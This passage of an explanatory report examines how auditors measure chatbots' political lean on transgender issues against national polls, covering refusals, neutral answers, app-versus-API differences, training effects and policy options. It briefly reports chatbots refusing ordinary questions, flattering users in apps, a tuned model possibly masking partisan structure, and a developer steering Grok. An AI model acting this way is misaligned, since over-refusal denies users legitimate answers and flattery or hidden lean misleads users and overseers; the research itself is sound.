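The invented chatbot would be 46 points more progressive than Thais and 77 points more than South Koreans on letting trans athletes compete by gender identity, based on support in the 2026 Ipsos survey. The gap would be 67.5 points against the simple average of the 26 countries, which is 22.5%.

Ipsos doesn't adjust its averages for population and, according to its *Pride Report 2026* (2026), doesn't intend them to "suggest a total result". Weighting the 26 countries by their approximate populations gives about 23%, so the adjustment hardly matters on this question. The missing countries matter much more, because the 26 contain only about a fifth of the world's people. If support in the rest of the world averaged 5%, the world figure would be about 9%, and the invented chatbot's gap with it would be 81 points. If support there averaged 40%, the world figure would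 be about 36% and the gap would be 54 points. The Ipsos data can't show which case is closer to the truth.

An auditor can test a claim about "most countries" without averaging across countries, by counting those where the chatbot chose the progressive answer more often than the public did. The auditor can also report how many countries had no usable poll.

An auditor could also compare a chatbot's positions with those of its users instead of the whole population. Users are probably younger than the general population. In a November 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 39% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat comfortable with trans athletes on teams that don't match their birth sex, compared with 27% of all adults and 19% of those aged 65 and over. Switching from all adults to the youngest group would reduce a chatbot's gap on this question by 12 points. Ipsos's samples in Thailand,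 Brazil and eight other countries are urban and educated, so they may also resemble chatbot users there more closely than they resemble the whole population. However, a chatbot that matches its users well could still be far from the public that will read its answers in news articles, school essays and official letters.

### The mix of questions

The same people's answers vary widely across transgender issues, so the choice of questions can affect the gap as much as the choice of country. On average across the 26 countries in the 2026 Ipsos survey, 73% wanted trans people protected from discrimination, 50% supported care for transgender teenagers with parental consent, 40% supported insurance coverage for gender transition and 22.5% supported trans athletes competing by gender identity. The invented chatbot's gaps on these questions would be 17, 40, 50 and 67.5 points.

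Suppose one auditor asks four questions about discrimination and one about sport, while another asks one about discrimination, two about sport and two about care for teenagers. If every question got the same answers as the Ipsos question on that issue, the first auditor would report an average gap of 27 points and the second a gap of 46, even though neither had written a biased question.

Auditors may also change the result unintentionally by dropping questions for technical reasons. Barmettler left out Smartvote's eight budget questions because their format didn't suit the analysis, but acknowledges that left and right often differ most on such questions. An audit of gender identity could have the same problem if the author dropped questions on medical care because models refused to answer them more often. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting results for each question separately.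 If they also want a total, choosing the weights before seeing any answers makes it harder to pick weights that suit a conclusion.

### Survey dates and model dates

Using an outdated survey would understate a chatbot's gap with public opinion almost as much in Canada as in Spain, because Canadian support for trans athletes competing by gender identity fell from 33% in 2021 to 17% in 2026. It would make little difference in South Africa, where support was 35% in 2021 and 38% in 2026. No single correction for a survey's age would work for every country or question.

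Audits often use old benchmarks. Barmettler compared models collected between January 2025 and March 2026 with answers that Swiss politicians gave before the 2023 election. The University of Copenhagen audit also used statements from 2022. Party positions on broad issues may not change much in four years, but opinion on trans athletes clearly can.

Models also change, and not always in a predictable direction. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six had moved one way politically and six the other. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update a model without announcing it, so even a named version can change. An old audit may overstate the current gap if the company has since tuned its model to give both sides.

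### Neutral answers and refusals

In an invented example, an auditor asks a chatbot ten times whether trans athletes should compete by gender identity. The chatbot answers yes three times, no once and neutrally six times. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 22% of respondents in Germany were in favour, 41% were opposed, and 37% took neither side or gave no answer. The table applies three common rules to both sets of answers.

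| Neutral answers | Chatbot, progressive / restrictive, % | German public, progressive / restrictive, % | Progressive gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75 / 25 | 35 / 65 | 40 |
| Counted in the total | 30 / 10 | 22 / 41 | 8 |
| Split evenly | 60 / 40 | 40.5 / 59.5 | 19.5 |

The same ten chatbot answers and the same poll give a gap of 8, 19.5 or 40 percentage points, depending on how the auditor counts neutral answers. An auditor who dropped the chatbot's neutral answers but kept the public's would compare 75% with 22% and report a gap of 53 points.

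Each rule measures something different. Dropping the neutral answers shows which side the chatbot takes when it takes one. Keeping them in the total shows how often a user would get a progressive answer. Splitting them counts each one as half an answer for each side. That is reasonable for an answer that gives both sides equal space, but not for a refusal, which contains no argument for either.

Ten runs are also too few. With three progressive answers out of ten, the chatbot's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Dropping the neutral answers makes the estimate even less precise, because the 75% then comes from only four answers.

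The Washington Post's test shows how misleading it can be to drop neutral answers. Schaul (2026) included the both-sides answers when reporting the results in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, only 3% of answers from OpenAI's model gave just the right-leaning side, the same share as for Gab's. Without the both-sides answers, the left-leaning share would rise from 80% to 96% for OpenAI's model and from 50% to 94% for Gab's, making the two look almost the same. Gemini, the most balanced model in the test, would have the highest left-leaning share, at 100%, because its few one-sided answers were all left-leaning.

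Researchers have handled missing answers in several ways:

- Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, compared older models with the European Social Survey. They left out people who refused or didn't know, and treated models' refusals as missing data. For at least one model they also left out the human answers that corresponded to its invalid ones, so the benchmark itself depended on what the model refused.
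- *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) turned politicians' attitudes into "yes" or "no" and discarded the neutral ones.
- Barmettler gave unusable Smartvote answers the midpoint score of 50 and excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Repeating the analysis with other scores, including 0 and 100, left the models' overall displacement to the left intact.

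On the Swiss referendums, Barmettler's treatment of refusals mattered more. Mistral's "yes" rate of 82% in Romansh would fall to about 48% if its refusals counted as "no". Refusal rates also depended on the prompt. Gemini's refusal rate on the German questions fell from 98% with a short summary to 13% with the full official text, while Grok refused more often with longer texts. An auditor can therefore raise or lower refusal rates by choosing how much background to supply.

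Models can also refuse prompts from one side of an issue more often than prompts from the other. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of prompts about international conflicts and recorded full refusal rates from 0% to 22%. One model refused only one version of the question in 18% of the pairs. The paper reports its bias index with and without pairs that contained refusals or rejected premises. An audit on transgender issues could do the same and publish the refusal rate for each side.

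### Chat apps and programming interfaces

Most auditors use software to query a model directly through a programming interface, but most people use a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, web search, memory of earlier chats and other features.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface (API) and the chatbot interface. They ran the tests between March and May 2026, sending each question through both interfaces within seconds and repeating it five times. Across seven versions of the chatbots and nine tests, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The ranking of the seven versions also changed, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two interfaces.

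None of the nine tests was political, so the 3.4 points can't be used to correct a gap on gender identity. In the most relevant test, on flattery, Wang and colleagues gave the models stories about personal conflicts, each in two versions with the moral roles reversed, and counted how often a model sided with the writer of both. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 28 points higher in the app than through the programming interface. If apps also agree more readily with users on politics, a user who reveals conservative or liberal views may get an answer further from the audited one than tests through the programming interface suggest.

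When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to their programming interface queries, the average absolute difference from the app's answers barely changed, falling from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those versions may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the app and the programming interface always ran exactly the same model, so some of the difference may come from using different models.

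Auditors also need to report other settings. Barmettler set the models' randomness, or "temperature", to zero so that others could reproduce the results. At that setting, a model that favours one answer by 60 to 40 will nearly always give that answer, so a modest preference looks like a firm position. A length limit can have an even larger effect, as repeating the Washington Post's test without its 30-word limit showed.

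The effect of web search is less clear. Wang and colleagues turned search off in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it. With search on, a chatbot's answer might depend on the sources it finds, such as the U.S. Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on trans athletes or an advocacy group's page. An auditor could run each question with search on and off, and save the pages the chatbot cited.

Text placed before the question can also change the gap. Geng and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person of a given sex, birth year and country, then asked whether gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish. On a five-point scale, its average answer for Germany was 1.37 points away from the average among actual Germans. Adding the person's occupation reduced the gap to 0.33. The study tested the model's imitation of people rather than its default answer, but it shows that one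 extra detail can remove most of a measured gap.

### Facts coded as opinions, and opinions coded as facts

Some survey questions have a correct answer. *Polls on Trans Issues Ignite a Debate That Ignores Their Many Limitations*, a review of American surveys by the trans news site Assigned Media, cites a YouGov poll in which 53% of respondents rejected the claim that transgender teachers "groom" children, 33% agreed with it and 14% weren't sure. A chatbot that always rejected the claim would be 47 points from the public. An auditor who coded the question as an opinion would count all 47 points as progressive bias, even though the chatbot had only rejected a false accusation against a whole group.

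The opposite error makes the gap look smaller. If an auditor treats medical care for transgender minors as scientifically settled, they will count a chatbot's one-sided support for it as accuracy and leave it out of the measured gap.

Deciding which questions are factual requires judgement. Alys Brooks, who wrote the Assigned Media review, had to mark the poll answers as correct or incorrect because the pollsters supplied no answer key. On the questions she treated as tests of knowledge, no more than 55% of respondents answered correctly. She left ambiguous questions unmarked, such as one about how much Joe Biden cares about transgender people, because respondents might have used it to judge his policies. Another author might well have chosen different questions to mark.

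One Ipsos question, about how much discrimination transgender people face, mixes fact and opinion. On average, 65% of respondents said a great deal or a fair amount, but in Japan 35% said so and 38% said little or none. Part of the difference could reflect real conditions in each country, so a chatbot that gave every user the same answer might be right about one country and wrong about another. An auditor could ask people with opposing views on transgender policy to label each question as fact or opinion, then set aside any they label differently.

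### Answers that sound acceptable

People sometimes tell pollsters what they think sounds acceptable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. If respondents hide restrictive views, the public looks more progressive than it is and the gap with a chatbot looks too small. Where restrictive views are more respectable, people may hide progressive views, making the gap look too large.

Researchers can reduce this bias by describing a situation and varying several details at once, so that respondents don't notice which detail is being studied. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave such descriptions to people and to 11 language models. In one of their four experiments, about 500 people in Germany imagined they were landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property, from 1 ("unlikely") to 5 ("likely"). The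 applicants differed in gender, whether they were trans, sexual orientation, occupation, hobbies and other details. Each person rated eight applicants. The models rated all 1,024 combinations, 200 times each.

The researchers used regression to estimate how much each detail changed the rating when everything else stayed the same. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower and trans men 0.20 points lower than men who weren't trans. For the six tuned models, the effects ranged from 0.05 points lower to 0.15 points higher, and most were close to zero. The base version of the largest Llama model rated trans women 0.18 points lower, much as people did, but its tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher.

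Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour that the models learned during tuning, so a method that makes people more candid doesn't do the same for models. They cite as support that the same models still favoured stereotypical answers about gender identity in a multiple-choice test when the text didn't contain enough information to answer. Their explanation doesn't fully fit this result, because the test also names the groups in its answer options. The researchers didn't look inside the models or train any, and they tested only open models from Mistral, Llama and Qwen, not the leading chatbots of 2026. The instructions also told people that some applicants were trans, which may have revealed part of the study's purpose. Respondents who guessed it could have raised their ratings, so the true penalty may be larger than 0.2 points.

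A model's polite answer is not a measurement error in an audit of what chatbots tell users, because users receive that answer whatever its cause. It becomes a problem when the auditor draws wider conclusions, since a chatbot that supports trans people's rights when asked directly might still treat a trans applicant worse when the prompt only hints at the person's identity. The landlord experiment measured treatment of individuals, so its results are weak evidence about positions on sport or official documents.

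### Design of a sound cross-national audit

A better audit would give models Ipsos' six questions on transgender policy with the same wording and answer options, using the pollster's translations. A new survey should add a question on changing a person's recorded sex, and ask separately about hormones and counselling, and about school sport and elite competition. Including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Egypt would fill some of the largest gaps in coverage. However, in countries that punish homosexuality or gender nonconformity, respondents might not answer honestly and could face risks if their answers leaked.

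The models should answer during the same weeks as the public, in every language of the survey and with no information about the user. About 400 runs per question would give a margin of error of roughly five points, similar to Ipsos' smaller national samples. Asking five chatbots six questions in 20 languages would then take 240,000 fixed-option queries. This is feasible through programming interfaces but not through apps. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 app queries every three hours, and at that rate the full set would take 200 days.

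The auditor could instead ask for free-text answers in the apps, running each question 20 times. That would take 12,000 queries, or ten days at the same rate. Running the same prompts through the API would show how much the app changes the answers. Readers from each country, with both progressive and restrictive views, would classify each answer as progressive, restrictive, neutral or a refusal, without knowing which chatbot wrote it.

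The auditor should publish the rules for classifying and counting answers before collecting any, then release every prompt and answer with its date, language, model version and settings. The survey data should include the people who took neither side. Another researcher could then drop the neutral answers, leave out the questions on sport or compare the chatbots with Thailand alone, and see how much the gap changes.

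## What the gap implies for how chatbots should answer

Even a perfectly measured gap between chatbots and the public would not settle how chatbots should answer. If a company trained its chatbot to campaign for one side of the dispute over trans athletes, users on the other side would have a strong complaint. The complaint is weaker if the lean comes from the mix of text online, and weaker still if the answers don't change anyone's mind.

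### Training text and tuning

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The text used for the base models contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They could also sample the tuning data for OLMo 3, where the ratio was 6.28 in the example answers that the model learned to imitate and 4.46 in the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, a smaller share of the tuning data was political.

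The left-leaning documents dealt more with LGBTQ rights and gender equality, and the right-leaning ones more with Christianity, taxation and gun laws. The imbalance may therefore be larger on transgender topics than on politics overall, though Ceron and colleagues did not measure this.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the training data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and they stress that the correlations don't prove that the data caused the answers. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the tuned versions, so tuning did not create the lean in that model.

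Tuning may still add to a lean that is already there. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave 12 political scales to a small Llama model before and after tuning. The tuned version was more liberal by an average of 11% of each scale's range, mostly because of one scale on sexism. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on that scale and the tuned model disagreed with all of them, a difference of 95%. Without it, the average falls to about 3%, and the tuned model was more conservative on four of the other 11 scales. Base models aren't trained to fill out questionnaires, so this one may have tended to agree with any statement. Faulborn and colleagues' much larger comparison is better evidence that tuning moves models left.

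Tuning also makes models take sides less often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models with politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version to 22.1% in the tuned version for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. A tuned model can therefore take sides less often but lean further left when it does.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied which part of tuning most changes a model's answers. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. Training on examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5 raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training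 on a set of synthetic task instructions raised that share by only 1 point, but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15.

Preference training came next and usually changed the models' stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset expressed nearly the same values. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support for climate action under one training method. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose paired answers expressed different values, preference training changed the stances more. Raters can evidently influence a model's politics, but only if the answers they choose between differ politically.

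Brookings recommends that companies recruit raters from a wider range of political and geographic backgrounds, but this might not be enough to remove a chatbot's lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models, the programs that learn to predict raters' choices. One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model from Gemma and another from Llama. For one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The test wasn't about politics, but it shows that identical ratings can produce different values in different models.

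A tuned model's neutral answers may also hide a lean. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) adjusted internal features linked to partisan politics in the base and tuned versions of one model. The base model's text moved in the direction of the adjustment, while the tuned model kept writing balanced text, for example about abortion. The paper concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure intact and only disconnects it from the output. However, the partisan score it reports for both versions follows arithmetically from the size of the adjustment, so the identical scores are weak evidence that the same structure survived. If it did survive, forced-choice prompts might bring out a lean that users rarely see.

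### Steering by a developer

Grok is the clearest case of deliberate steering. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. According to Brookings, the version released the next day answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

A single line of instructions can have a similar effect. X has a feature that uses Grok to explain a post to readers. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested it on abortion posts using the instructions X had published. Grok's explanations agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline. They don't show whether X intended that difference.

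Retraining can also shift a model's answers. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes models trained towards left-wing or right-wing views. Training towards the right had the larger effect because the models started on the left, but most of the right-trained models still leaned left in free text. Answers on transgender people can change as well. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of such steering, includes a model's answer that greater social acceptance of transgender people is "somewhat bad for society". The technology can therefore produce answers other than those the major chatbots give.

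None of this research isolates the cause of the lean on transgender questions. Most of it is consistent with an unplanned lean in the training text that tuning strengthens, rather than a deliberate effort by programmers. But companies now test their models for political bias before release, so a company that finds a lean and doesn't correct it has chosen to keep it.

### Effects on people's opinions

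Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. The whole effect came from models told to argue for one side, which shifted attitudes by over 10 points more than models without such instructions. When the models conversed normally, the researchers found no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter.

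The experiment is reassuring about default answers, since a chatbot with a mild progressive lean probably doesn't change many people's minds in one conversation about trans athletes. But it can't rule out an effect from hundreds of conversations over several years, and its results combine several policy issues. The experiment also shows how much influence a company could gain by instructing its chatbot to argue for one side. Voters who followed the news closely were no harder to persuade than others.

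Chatbots can also influence opinion by editing what people write to each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve human-written posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. In one experiment, a Gemma model's edits made posts more favourable, on average, to feminism and every other topic tested except atheism. Gender identity was not among the topics.

To estimate the effect on a social network, the team adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person repeatedly updates theirs:

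New opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here λ is how stubborn the person is. The AI system edits every post before anyone reads it:

Opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the opinion that the system pulls towards and m is how much of the writer's own opinion survives. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53. But people then write new posts based on the edited ones, and opinions settle where x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08), which gives about 0.59. The final shift is almost three times the size of a single edit. These numbers are invented, and people who are more stubborn or who write their own posts would move less.

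### Staying close to public opinion

A popular chatbot reaches more people than any newspaper columnist, and the company that makes it is unelected. One view is that such a company shouldn't take the minority side in a policy dispute, especially in countries where it has no roots. Hall defends a version of this view in *AI's Political Architecture*. He argues that neither governments nor a few executives should choose a model's default worldview, and that companies can base it on "the pulse of the American people". He proposes that the public rate answers for slant, not that chatbots repeat the majority's opinion. Hall discloses that Meta pays him for advice on matters unrelated to this research.

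A chatbot that repeated the majority's opinion would have to change its answers from country to country and over time. It would support a third gender option on passports in Spain and oppose one in Great Britain. Support for banning gender-transition care for minors became the majority view among Americans between Pew's 2022 and 2025 surveys, so the chatbot would have begun to support a ban too, whether or not the medical evidence had changed.

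Majorities can also be badly wrong. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that in the World Values Survey, 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. Few people would want a chatbot to tell users in Tajikistan that it depends on the circumstances.

A more modest version of the position, that chatbots should only avoid campaigning against public opinion, avoids these problems. The persuasion experiment supports it, since the models that changed minds were those arguing for one side. A chatbot could still write a persuasive essay on request, as long as it would write one for either side. But the rule doesn't settle what a chatbot should say when a user simply asks whether trans women should compete in women's sport.

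### Presenting the main views and taking none

A chatbot could answer that question by describing the main views fairly and leaving the choice to the user. Americans seem to like this approach. In research by Hall and his colleagues, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a perceived slant higher in quality than slanted ones, including answers slanted towards their own party. Maximum equal approval turns a similar idea into a formal standard.

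From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall notes that many people think it led stations to avoid controversy instead. A chatbot company could easily do the same by having its model refuse every question about trans people. Stanford researchers cited by Brookings consider perfect neutrality impossible, but accept refusal as one way to approximate it, along with presenting all reasonable viewpoints and labelling biased answers.

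Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. An auditor could measure an answer's coverage of viewpoints by listing the views people hold and checking which ones appear. The simplest score is the share of listed views that the answer includes. Another adds up the percentages of the public who hold each included view. The table shows an invented public and two invented answers about trans women in women's sport.

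| View | Share of the public, % | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base all teams on sex at birth | 35 | Included | Included |
| Base only elite teams on sex at birth | 25 | | Included |
| Allow trans women after hormone treatment | 15 | | |
| Let each sport decide | 15 | | |
| Allow trans women at every level | 10 | Included | |
| **Views covered, %** | | 40 | 40 |
| **Public covered, %** | | 45 | 60 |

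Answer A gives the two opposite positions, as many both-sides answers do, and leaves out the 55% of people in the middle. Answer B gives only two restrictive views, yet it gets the same score on the first measure and a higher score on the second. Weighting by public support rewards leaving out minority views, while counting all views equally lets an auditor raise an answer's score by splitting one view on the list into two. Neither measure shows whether the answer described a view in terms its holders would accept.

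Chatbots can also wrongly treat questions of fact as matters of opinion. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and its answer was that each individual should decide. Google soon fixed this. Hall concludes that models should set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state the answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He acknowledges that it is enormously difficult to decide which questions are settled.

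A single question about trans people often combines factual questions and questions of values. A user who asks whether teenagers should get puberty blockers is asking what the drugs do, how strong the evidence is, and who should decide when the evidence is uncertain. A chatbot could answer the first two parts directly, including any disagreement among medical reviewers, and set out the main views only on the third. That is more useful than one paragraph for and one against, although people would still argue about the summary of the evidence.

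### Following human rights and professional bodies

Human rights exist partly to protect minorities from majorities, so it would be odd for a chatbot to stop supporting them whenever a poll turned against a minority. On this view, the gap with the public isn't a fault. The president of GLAAD similarly rejects neutrality on LGBTQ equality. Neuman and colleagues also deny that the lean is an error. They compare chatbots to people behind John Rawls' "veil of ignorance", who choose fair rules without knowing their own race, class or gender. The comparison is generous, since they concede that the training text is unrepresentative, and a model that learned from such text is not ignorant in the way Rawls meant.

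Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that closeness to Western publics has benefits. They gave the World Values Survey to five older models and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. An answer counted as a human rights violation if at least two of three language models judged that it violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of one of three regional charters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to Western publics, and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, was furthest away. The table gives the share of each model's answers that counted as violations.

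| Charter | GPT-3.5, % | GPT-4, % | Llama-3, % | Qwen, % | BLOOM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Arab Charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African Charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Under the Universal Declaration, the two models closest to Western publics had the fewest violations and BLOOM had the most. BLOOM agreed, for example, that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. But under all three regional charters, BLOOM had slightly fewer violations than GPT-3.5, and under the ASEAN declaration GPT-3.5 had the most of any model. GPT-4 consistently had the fewest, which could reflect better tuning as much as Western values. Five models are too few to separate these explanations.

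The judging is a further weakness. Zhou and colleagues had two people check 150 answers and called in an expert when the two disagreed. The judges matched the final human verdict 91% of the time, but only about 14% of the answers in the whole study counted as violations. If the checked sample was similar, a judge that never found a violation would have been right about 86% of the time. The human checkers disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination, the subjects closest to gender identity, and the judges made most of their mistakes on the answers the checkers disagreed about.

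The three judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also among the models being judged. Requiring two judges to agree limits the effect of a judge favouring itself, and BLOOM's poor result under the Universal Declaration suggests that self-favouring was not decisive. A more basic problem is that the judges counted at least one description of an abuse as a violation. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM chose "fairly often", and the judges classed this as a violation of political rights even though the answer doesn't approve of the practice. The survey has about 280 items, so the largest difference between models under the Universal Declaration, 3.7 points, amounts to about ten answers, and a few mistakes of this kind could change the ranking.

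The study has no question on transgender people. Even without flaws, it would not settle what human rights require on the most disputed policies. Human-rights law does give a chatbot some basis for answering questions about official documents, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2002 that Britain had to legally recognise the gender of a trans woman who had had surgery. But the Universal Declaration, adopted in 1948, contains nothing about gender identity or who should compete in women's sport. Some people may see excluding trans women from a women's race as discrimination, while others may see including them as denying other women equal opportunity.

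Deferring to medical bodies doesn't settle the matter either, because they disagree. After the Cass Review, the NHS in England stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers to children with gender dysphoria. A 2025 guideline by medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland allows them in some cases, and in 2023 the American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for access to treatment. A chatbot that deferred to experts would have to choose which country's experts to follow. It can still report accurately what each body recommends and how strong each considers the evidence.

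### Adapting to the country or the user

The fourth option is to give different answers to different people, as Sam Altman expects future versions of ChatGPT to do within limits. The best argument for this is that a few American companies shouldn't export one set of values to the whole world.

Chatbots should plainly adapt to the user's country on matters of fact and law. A user in Poland who asks how to change the sex on a birth certificate needs the Polish procedure. It is harder to defend changing a chatbot's stance to match local opinion. People within a country disagree, and a trans teenager in Hungary is as much a Hungarian user as a voter who opposes care for trans teenagers. If the chatbot adopted the majority's view, it might tell the teenager that she shouldn't have access to treatment. In a country that punishes public support for LGBT rights, the government might demand such answers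 in the name of local values.

Adapting answers to each user's views would avoid this problem but create another. A mother who opposes puberty blockers and a daughter who wants them could get opposite accounts of the evidence from the same chatbot, and each could quote it against the other. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that voters were persuaded less when a model's arguments opposed their own party. A chatbot that supported its users' existing beliefs might therefore be more persuasive than one that challenged them, and would tend to push people further apart.

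Current models are not well suited to national adaptation anyway. In the experiment on political training across languages, training a model to the left or right shifted its answers in every language tested, and on most issues the shift did not differ significantly between languages. A company that tuned its model to suit one country could therefore change its answers in others. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) identifies refusals as another obstacle. Among 29 sensitive survey questions, models refused those on LGBTQ+ subjects most often, 42% of the time, although the answers they did give were reasonably accurate. Safety training apparently kept them from sharing some of what they had learned about local opinion. A chatbot can usefully tell a user what most people in her country think without agreeing with them.

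### The American order and company policies

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings points out that the order's list of ideological biases includes "transgenderism", along with unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order also gives the example of a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

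The order tells developers not to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. But it names "transgenderism" as an example of bias, which takes a side on part of the question models are supposed to be neutral about. An official could read this as a ban on asserting that a trans woman is a woman, or as a ban on explaining the concept at all. A chatbot could still present both sides under the first reading, but under the second it would have to leave out the view, held by nearly a third of Americans, that gender can differ from sex at birth.

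In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The order lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. It doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, though a company may well prefer to sell the government the same model the public uses. Hall objects that the administration's policy offers no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias or avoid government censorship.

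The order had no obvious early effect on the mainstream chatbots. Apart from Grok's move to the right, the main change Brookings found in autumn 2025 was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more questions. Some of its answers included a note that the choice was arbitrary and made because the researchers insisted. Brookings suspects that Anthropic had added safeguards, but doesn't link them to the order.

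The companies' published rules mostly combine the second position with parts of the third. Under OpenAI's specification, its models should describe significant views fairly where a topic has several, and say clearly that grave abuses such as slavery are wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and be reticent about its own opinions, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Under either document, a model could answer a question about puberty blockers differently depending on whether it treats the question as one of evidence or of values.

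Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, told the Washington Post that users need "some clarity" about companies' value systems (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). General promises of fairness don't provide that clarity on transgender topics. A company could publish the instructions its raters receive for questions on sport, documents and medical care, along with examples of answers it considers acceptable. Users could then see what the company had chosen, even if they disagreed.
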